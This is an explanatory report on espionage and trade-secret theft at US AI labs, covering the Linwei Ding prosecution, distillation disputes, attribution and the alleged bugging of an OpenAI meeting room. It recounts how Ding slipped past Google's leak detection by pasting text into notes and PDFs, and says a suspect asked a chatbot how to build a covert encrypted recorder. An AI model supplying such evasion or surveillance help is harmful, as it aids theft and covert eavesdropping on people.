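# Espionage and intellectual-property theft at AI labs, and the labs' relationship with US intelligence agencies

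## What AI labs hold, who wants it and how such cases become known

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Foreign governments, rival companies and some of the labs' own staff have reasons to want what these labs hold. The New York Times reported in December 2026, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that spies were targeting the leading US labs more often and more aggressively. The threat comes from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of that report by the Indian news agency IANS. US intelligence and law-enforcement agencies investigate such cases and warn companies about them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also directed agencies to help willing AI companies protect their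 technology and vet their staff.

### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model on their own computers. According to RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organisation, a rival who wants to reproduce the weights needs the chips, training data and know-how that went into them. A thief with a stolen copy needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture (the structure that the numbers fill), which the weights themselves may reveal. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while processing a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost less than half a cent in 2024. Those prices have since changed, and training has become more expensive. The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and restrictions. However, the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes,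 and a transfer of that size is easier to notice.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models efficiently, are much less bulky, and some can be explained in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a rival who stole a year of progress could match a result with roughly a third of the computing power.

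According to the same study, stolen methods help a thief build the next several models, whereas stolen weights only let the thief use one. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have had a better way to finish every model they trained afterwards. Stolen methods are of little use, though, to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Worry about this kind of loss predates most of the cases. An older essay, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, listed "algorithmic secrets" alongside weights among the things the labs were failing to protect.

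Hardware and software designs get less attention, although the best-known prosecution is about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes specifications for Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. These designs cover the infrastructure Google uses to make its models, not the models themselves, and would save a thief years of engineering and trial and error. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the blueprints were also meant to reduce Google's dependence on chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. A Chinese company that US export controls cut off from the best Nvidia chips would have an obvious use for such plans, if it could find someone to manufacture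 the hardware.

Model outputs are the answers that a lab's model gives to its users. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and labs routinely do it with their own models. The dispute concerns large-scale collection without the lab's permission, which a rival can do without breaking into the lab's systems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists what the rival gets: fresh training data, step-by-step reasoning to imitate, a filter for cleaning other data, and a grader for its own model's attempts. The rival saves the cost of producing all this, and much of the computing happens on American machines. CNAS concedes that properly measuring how much a rival gains would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

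### Four situations that news reports merge

1. A state steals from a lab. Its officers, or people they direct, go after the secrets. In November 2026 US prosecutors made an accusation of this type concerning Palantir, a data and defence company that is not a frontier lab. As Durns (2026), in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, recounts, they charged a 25-year-old Russian with watching and following its employees, and the FBI said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and paid him.
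2. A company steals from a lab, with or without its government's help. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei is a convicted corporate thief, though not of an AI lab's secrets: a federal jury found it guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets, as Davis (2026), in *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*, reported. Trade-secret theft means taking confidential business information for someone's economic benefit, and prosecutors can prove it without mentioning a government.
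3. An employee steals for personal gain, perhaps to start a company or to land a better job. Ding's conviction for trade-secret theft stands. In August 2026 the judge threw out his convictions for economic espionage, the graver crime of stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit.
4. A state uses a lab's model to spy on others. Here the lab loses no secrets and the victim is somebody else. Google has described Chinese hackers who put AI on the networks they breach, and attackers who automate large parts of an intrusion, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). A lab can act against this only if the hackers use a model that runs on its own servers. If they have downloaded a free one, there is no account to close.

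Some cases cannot be classified yet. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reported. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and they say that what he meant to do with the audio files on his computer is still under investigation. His case might belong under any of the first three headings, or under none of them.

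Merging state espionage with other kinds of theft misleads readers. *China's spy network in the Golden State*, a Los Angeles Times article by Winton and Jarvie, includes "software engineer at Google" in a list of roles that Chinese spies have assumed. It appeared after the judge had found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The IANS summary also repeats the January verdict and omits the August ruling. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Counterintelligence officers can pursue a foreign service and sanctions can hurt a company, but the useful tools against a lone engineer with a personal cloud account are access controls and prosecution.

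### The government bodies that recur

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, which is called signals intelligence, and helps defend US military and other sensitive networks.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and has no police powers.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and leads the hunt for foreign spies inside the United States.
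- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian government bodies and private companies protect their networks. It is not a spy agency.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, here the White House science office, advises the president and coordinates policy. It has no investigators of its own.
- China's Ministry of State Security is the country's main civilian intelligence service, and works both abroad and at home.

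The NSA, the CIA and the intelligence arm of the FBI belong to the US intelligence community, the group of agencies that collect and analyse intelligence.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A court finding deserves the most weight, because the defence has been able to challenge the evidence, a criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and neither judge nor jury should have a stake in the result. But a guilty verdict establishes only what the statute requires prosecutors to prove. Courthouse News reported that the judge in Ding's case ruled before trial that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so even the original verdict did not establish that Beijing ordered it. Readers of the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, could easily think otherwise,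 because it quotes an FBI official saying that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors and the FBI write such releases to deter other thieves and take credit for convictions, and the releases stay online when a judge later throws out part of the verdict.

Criminal complaints and indictments come next. In a complaint, an investigator swears to the facts before a judge. A grand jury issues an indictment, normally after hearing only the prosecution's side. Both require only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. These documents are often the best account of how a theft worked, because they give dates, file counts and methods that the defence can later check. They are weakest on motive. A heading in Ding's indictment states as fact that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, but the judge found the evidence of that intent insufficient.

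Company disclosures rank third. A lab's logs show who opened an account, how they paid, where the traffic came from and what they asked, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Just Security recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic gave figures to support its accusations against three Chinese developers, and OpenAI took its own complaint about one of them, DeepSeek, to a House committee. The labs also have money at stake. CNAS, which takes their side, notes that their strategies depend on having more capable proprietary systems than their competitors. Accusing a cheaper rival of copying also lets a lab explain away the rival's success. Labs have less reason to disclose break-ins, which embarrass them and alarm their customers. One should therefore expect to hear a lot about copying and little about break-ins, regardless of how common each is. Security firms also publish this kind of evidence,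 and they profit from selling protection against the attackers they describe.

An agency advisory is a published warning, usually with advice on defence. In September 2026 the NSA announced one, issued jointly with the FBI and CISA, on distillation by companies based in China. Such agencies may have intercepted messages that no lab could obtain, and they may know more than anyone about who gave the orders. They rank below the companies here because they protect their sources, so the public often gets a conclusion without the evidence. If an advisory repeats what a lab told the government, the two count as one source.

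Governments also have policies to promote. In April 2026, the White House science office accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the charge could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington has its own interest in denying the accusations, and TechRadar reported that it denied them and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously.

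Anonymous officials and employees rank last as sources because readers cannot judge their access or motives, though they may be telling the truth and are sometimes the only people who can. An official may want a bigger budget or a tougher policy, or may hold a grudge over the closure of a unit. An anonymous claim is somewhat stronger when several people make it. Six people told The New York Times that the Trump administration had disbanded a strike force against technology theft, a simple fact that all six could have known. An engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper that a woman had approached him at a gym and that he later learned she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, which supports his claims that they met and that he was warned about her, but the grounds for the warning remain unknown.

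Named witnesses are better sources, though not always better for proving a case. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. These officials know the agencies, but they were giving an opinion about the agencies' performance.

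A claim can also move up the ranking without new evidence when officials repeat it. In November 2026 three House committee chairmen, writing on congressional letterhead, described a woman who had been involved with Nvidia's chief executive as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, which attributes the claim to the press. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated, and the Nvidia chief has told House committee leaders that he does not believe she was a spy.

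A case appears in any of these sources only if somebody detects it and somebody then chooses to talk about it, so a competent theft may never become public. Official counts do not fill this gap. IANS cites a Pentagon counterintelligence agency that identified roughly 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same interval, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so the two measures do not show a consistent trend. The figures also cover defence contractors and universities with security clearances, so they are weak evidence about AI labs.

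### Attribution

Attribution means judging, with a stated degree of confidence, who is behind an intrusion, an account or a campaign. This takes at least three judgements, as an invented example shows, and most of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as one.

Suppose a lab notices 3,000 new accounts that ask its model for worked solutions to programming problems, day and night. The traffic comes from an internet address in Shenzhen. That is a Chinese address, and it tells the lab which machine last relayed the requests. Anyone, anywhere, could have rented that machine or hijacked it. (The reverse holds too: a user in Shenzhen can rent a server in Ohio.)

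The lab digs further and finds that many of the accounts share a payment card belonging to Blue Heron AI, an imaginary Shenzhen firm, and that some of the prompts name the firm's unreleased model. The lab now has good evidence that a Chinese company is involved. It should still check whether the firm's managers knew, whether one engineer acted alone, or whether a reseller was using the firm's card.

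None of the evidence so far shows that the Chinese state was involved. Proof would require an order, a contract, a ministry payment, or an intelligence officer taking part in the conversation. A government subsidy to Blue Heron would not be enough, nor would the army's later use of its model, since a state can benefit from a theft it never requested. The lab's logs are unlikely to contain such proof. An intelligence agency might have it but might never disclose it.

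Reports can blur these findings by changing a word or two. The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, accuses "China-based artificial intelligence companies". It names six firms and says that the Chinese government was likely aware, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. Yet the headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) attributes all of the activity to China. The science office's April memo, as quoted by CNAS, refers to foreign entities "principally based in China", while the opening sentence in Axios refers to "China-backed actors", which adds a claim of government support.

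Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that a group of hackers impersonated officials and an Anthropic employee in emails to US experts on AI policy, and that the security firm Proofpoint calls the group "China-aligned". The label suggests that the group's targets suit Beijing's interests, but does not by itself establish who employs the hackers.

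## Trade-secret theft and economic espionage: the Linwei Ding case

Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, with theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of the federal criminal code and economic espionage under section 1831. Congress created both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both require that the information be a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and that it is valuable because it is secret. The accused must also have knowingly stolen it, copied it, passed it on, or kept it while knowing that it was stolen. The crimes differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about the accused's state of mind. The comparison below follows the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's superseding indictment of Ding and the penalties that Reuters reported.

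| | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands to gain | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of gain | Economic | Any benefit |
| State of mind about the gain | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know of it | Not an element |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

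In some respects economic espionage is easier to prove than trade-secret theft, since prosecutors need not show that anyone would make money or that the owner would suffer. But they must show that the accused intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign "instrumentality", meaning a body that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. Before trial, Ding argued that he could not be guilty because he had never disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco rejected this argument. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that section 1831 does not require disclosure and that "benefit" can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

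### What Ding copied, and how

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. Prosecutors sorted the secrets he took into seven categories: three for Google's own AI chips (TPUs), two for its graphics-chip machines and two for its network card.

On his Google laptop, Ding copied material from internal documents into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google cloud account, none of which required hacking. He first did this on May 21, 2022. He uploaded 129 files that day and nearly 600 within about two months, according to a long account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine. Google's software for detecting confidential files leaving its network relied on contextual information such as the author's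 identifier and the folder a document came from. A member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting removed this information.

Published totals for the theft vary because some cover everything Ding transferred and others cover only the material prosecutors claimed as trade secrets. Ding transferred 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to the government's figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of those documents as trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict are the pages that contained those secrets.

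### Two companies in China

Ding had been looking for work in China since 2020 through a recruiter, who put him in touch with six companies without much success. One interviewer worried that his experience was too specific to Google. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he had a call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that needed a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). In August, according to The Wire China, Yuan asked him about Google's internal document library and whether he would tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding thought this should wait until he was back. He wrote that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once one had left the job.

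Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and did not tell Google about Rongshu. OpenAI released ChatGPT during his stay, and the two men began planning a supercomputer for training language models. In April 2023 they pitched the idea to three private investors, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, which all turned it down. Ding resigned from Rongshu late that month. The main series of uploads ended on May 2.

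Ding founded his second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, himself. Prosecutors say in the indictment that he had done so by May 30, 2023, when he applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains startups. The Wire China reports that it was formally incorporated in October. When MiraclePlus asked for references, Ding named a Google vice-president who had never met him. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding had set up the vice-president's email account himself, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call. In November MiraclePlus agreed to invest for seven percent of Zhisuan. A company document from that month describes Google's platform of ten thousand chips and includes the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

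Ding also began dealing with Chinese state bodies that autumn. In November 2023 he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan. His slides for investors listed the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and a think tank of the industry ministry as prospective customers. Around the start of December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the state schemes that offer salaries or research money to people who bring knowledge home from abroad. He wrote that his product would give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

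### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. According to The Wire China, there were 66 files, some with information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8, when it was one in the morning where Ding was. Ding said that he had wanted a record of his own work and was not leaving the company. He signed an affidavit that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. While Ding was away, his intern had been scanning his badge at the office door in California so that he would appear to be at work.

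Google had a safeguard against this trick. In the indictment, prosecutors describe an "Impossible Location Signal", which alerts the security team when an employee's account connects from one place and their badge opens a door in another. Prosecutors had to prove that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and they cite the signal as evidence. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case.

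A still-unidentified outsider then told Google about a talk Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within hours, in late December. Its investigators reviewed his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, and on January 5, 2024, Google referred him to the FBI. Agents searched his home the next day, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. He told them that he took notes "only for my career". The agents had not read Ding his rights, so the judge excluded the interview and the jury did not hear that statement.

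### The verdict

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025, a new indictment raised the total to 14, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the files were personal notes and that Google and the government were turning workplace rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee". An expert witness for Ding found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody. His other lawyer, Grant Fondo, emphasised this in closing, saying that for months Ding "apparently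 intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in less than three hours, a short time for a case involving 105 technical documents and two crimes with different mental elements.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. In late June 2026 he refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he decided that they had not. He had explored the reasoning behind that decision with the lawyers at a hearing in June.

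1. A person commits economic espionage only if he intends or knows, at the time of the theft, that a foreign government will benefit. An ambition he develops later does not change what he did earlier.
2. The theft that prosecutors put to the jury was the copying between May 2022 and April 2023. By the end of April, Chhabria said at the hearing, that crime was complete.
3. The evidence of dealings with state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. Chhabria found it very hard to conclude that Ding had the intent in April "based on what he did in September or October".
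4. Nothing else at trial connected the copying to a government. In a passage of the order that MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes, Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the state, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".
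5. Ding also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. But prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was itself a theft, so the jury could not have convicted him on that basis.

Chhabria concluded that no rational jury could have found the required intent or knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. He called this "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

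The acquittal depends mostly on the dates, and less on the remark about making money. Someone who plans to sell a state-owned company a supercomputer based on stolen designs presumably knows that the company will benefit, even if he cares only about his own profit, and such knowledge is sufficient under section 1831. Chhabria had ruled before trial that a plan to provide services to government bodies would satisfy the statute. He was much more doubtful of the government's broader theories, under which it was enough that Ding knew of China's AI policies and hoped to advance them.

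In one of the government's two replies on the dates, prosecutor Casey Boome argued that because Ding eventually sought Chinese state partners, jurors could infer that he had planned to do so since May 2022. Juries often infer intent from what a defendant did later. In this case, though, Ding's dealings with Rongshu and with private investors in April 2023 weaken that inference, because they suggest that his plans during the copying were commercial.

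Another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, gave a better answer when she said the uploads and the December download were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets and the same goal. If that is right, the crime continued into December 2023, after Ding had pitched to state-owned companies, and there is no gap in time. But every count in the indictment covers a period ending on April 17, 2023. Fondo told the judge that prosecutors could have cured the problem at trial "with a few sentences". An indictment on similar facts that also charged the later download might survive.

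Ding's clumsiness also seems to have helped him. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the order describes the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* wrongly attributes the ruling to a failure to prove that Ding "was working for China", which the statute does not require.

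### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

Other engineers have received longer sentences than Ding. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car secrets from Google as he left for Uber, got 18 months in 2020 in a case with no connection to China, according to Rosenblatt's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020). Chenguang Gong received 46 months and a $100,000 fine after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. His files concerned military sensors that detect missile launches,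 which probably explains much of the difference. Levandowski's case is the closer comparison, and it is hard to see any extra punishment for the Chinese connection in Ding's sentence.

The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding has appealed his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can appeal this kind of acquittal because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. Like Chhabria, the appeals court must decide whether any rational jury could have convicted on this evidence, viewed in the way most favourable to the prosecution.

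### Tools that need no proof about a foreign government

Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging trade-secret theft without economic espionage. In February 2026 a grand jury in the same federal district indicted three engineers for conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice. It accused them of stealing processor-security secrets from Google and other technology companies and transferring some of those secrets to Iran. If the case goes to a jury, prosecutors will not have to show that the engineers meant to help the Iranian government or knew that they would.

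Sanctions require even less. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft from Google, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It listed Zhisuan for having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of American trade secrets, and MiraclePlus for financial or other support connected to the theft. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), it listed the other three, two MiraclePlus funds and a company that one of the funds owns, only for those ties. None of these grounds requires a foreign government to be involved, and the department did not have to convince a jury. According to IANS, the department said the theft benefited Ding and Chinese technology companies, which fits the part of the verdict that survived.

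Oddly, the list omits Rongshu, the company that was courting Ding while he did most of the copying, but includes MiraclePlus. In their own account of the trial, prosecutors described MiraclePlus as having been deceived by Ding, and it signed its investment agreement months after the main uploads had stopped. A court would have wanted to know what MiraclePlus knew about the origin of the technology.

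The sanctions are also limited. China Money Network (2026), a news service on Chinese investment, reported that Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, but that the Treasury list naming them does not block their property. Some transactions to wind down existing business may continue until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Losing American investors could still hurt a venture-capital firm. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious," promised unspecified countermeasures, and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

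The government had first used the act only that February, when it sanctioned a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies accused of brokering secrets stolen from a US firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Another law firm's note, Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026), explains that sanctions are attractive because lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when whoever profits from a theft is abroad, beyond the reach of US courts.

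The Pangang case shows that a prosecution can fail even when the defendant's link to a state is plain. The Justice Department had pursued Pangang, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, for economic espionage for 15 years. It dropped the charges for good in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Sanctions are quicker and easier to justify, but the accused cannot test the evidence at trial. They also do little to deter an engineer in California who has no company to sanction.

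### The dispute over prosecuting Chinese-born scientists

Critics argue that these prosecutions treat Chinese origin as grounds for suspicion. Their main example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from President Trump's first term that included mostly failed cases against US academics of Chinese origin. A judge acquitted one of them, Professor Anming Hu, on every charge in 2021, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) records. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The department now wanted to bring cases like Ding's, which concerned a critical technology and thousands of copied pages.

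The department faced the same criticism in Ding's case. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to *USA v. Ding*, Law360's running summary of the proceedings. After the verdict, Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected that claim in June 2026, Law360 reported.

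Boome, the prosecutor, had answered the broader criticism in front of the jury, saying that Ding's crime was building a company in China on technology that belonged to someone else and then offering it to a foreign government. "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," Boome said, nor is it a crime to leave Google to start a company there.

This reply is convincing for the theft counts. Ding copied the files and lied to Google's investigator about it, and Levandowski's prosecution shows that the Justice Department also pursues such thefts when they have no connection to China. The reply is weaker for the espionage counts. Section 1831 applies equally to every foreign government, but prosecutors choose when to use it, and here they used it on evidence that the judge found insufficient. An engineer born in China with ordinary business contacts there is at greater risk of an espionage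 charge than a colleague born in Ohio who copies the same files.

While Ding and his staff were touring China in search of partners, an employee compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left the United States during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s and later helped China build its first intercontinental ballistic missile. Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here."

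## Insiders, recruited sources and false applicants

Ding had permission to read the documents he copied, as insiders usually do. An insider is an employee, contractor or other person who misuses authorised access. Some insiders act alone, to get rich, land a better job or settle a grudge. Others work for a foreign intelligence service that has recruited them, or has cultivated them by building a friendship or romance before asking for secrets. A false applicant gains access by getting a job under somebody else's name.

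A lab's logs can look the same in all of these cases, because they show a valid account opening files it is authorized to open. Most of the evidence that distinguishes the cases is outside the lab, in private messages, bank records and identity documents.

| Route | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that fits but proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Employee acting alone | Notes or messages showing that the plan and its purpose were the employee's own | No known foreign contact |
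| Recruited or cultivated source | Requests from an intelligence officer before the theft, payment for it, or delivery of the material | Relatives, friends, travel or job offers abroad |
| False applicant | Stolen or forged documents, or a work laptop in one country and its user in another | A thin online history, or reluctance to appear on camera |

Most of the cases newspapers report belong in the right-hand column. A case can also involve more than one route, since an employee who copies files for his own purposes may look for a foreign buyer a year later.

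### A dispute with no state in it

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. If the allegations are true, the job offer would be enough to explain the copying, without any involvement by an intelligence service.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself over staff it had hired from xAI. In January 2026 Judge Rita Lin said she was inclined to dismiss that suit, because xAI had not directly linked the hiring to any misuse of its secrets, according to The Vibes' *Federal Judge signals likely dismissal of xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An employee may bring stolen files to a new employer who never asked for them. The same gap separates an engineer from a foreign government that would like what he has, and prosecutors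 who want to allege espionage have to close it with evidence of the same kind.

### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about September 30, 2026, hidden in toilet paper in the USB socket behind a television. The television was in a San Francisco meeting room that executives use. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted.

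The room was a good place to hide a microphone because, according to prosecutors, people there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. A microphone can pick up algorithmic secrets without touching the company's network, so software that monitors large file transfers would not detect it.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had used its own models to understand the device and "where it had come from", and that this led it to a specific employee. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September. He was not authorized to use it. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and later fired him.

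Prosecutors allege that on October 5 a camera filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), an account of the complaint. Before September 28 he had also used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars.

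Prosecutors also say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, make it start when someone spoke, add "live listening" through a browser and encrypt the memory card. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes several of these prompts.

Some later reports confuse the dates. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the October 5 footage as showing Alfozan planting the recorder, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier. According to prosecutors, the footage shows a man checking behind a television, so the case that Alfozan planted the recorder depends on the other evidence.

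FBI agents arrested Alfozan on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. The charge does not require prosecutors to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets, that he passed them to anyone or that a government wanted them. Prosecutors have not said what he planned to do with the recordings.

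In the press release announcing the charge, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI director, Kash Patel, called such work a counterintelligence priority. The complaint itself does not allege spying, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) points out.

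### What the bail dispute added

Prosecutors disclosed the Saudi connection in an October 18 memo arguing that Alfozan would flee. They said he was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in the kingdom. Alfozan had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors added that he had two Saudi bank accounts and that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. His wife and infant son had left the country the day after his arrest.

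Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had bought their tickets. The tickets were business class, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that his lawyers said he bought the original one-way tickets, for October 12, more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, so that the family could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and was due for a citizenship interview in November. The Jerusalem Post attributes to investigators the claim that the Saudi government booked the original flights too, which should be easy to check if the defence can produce a receipt.

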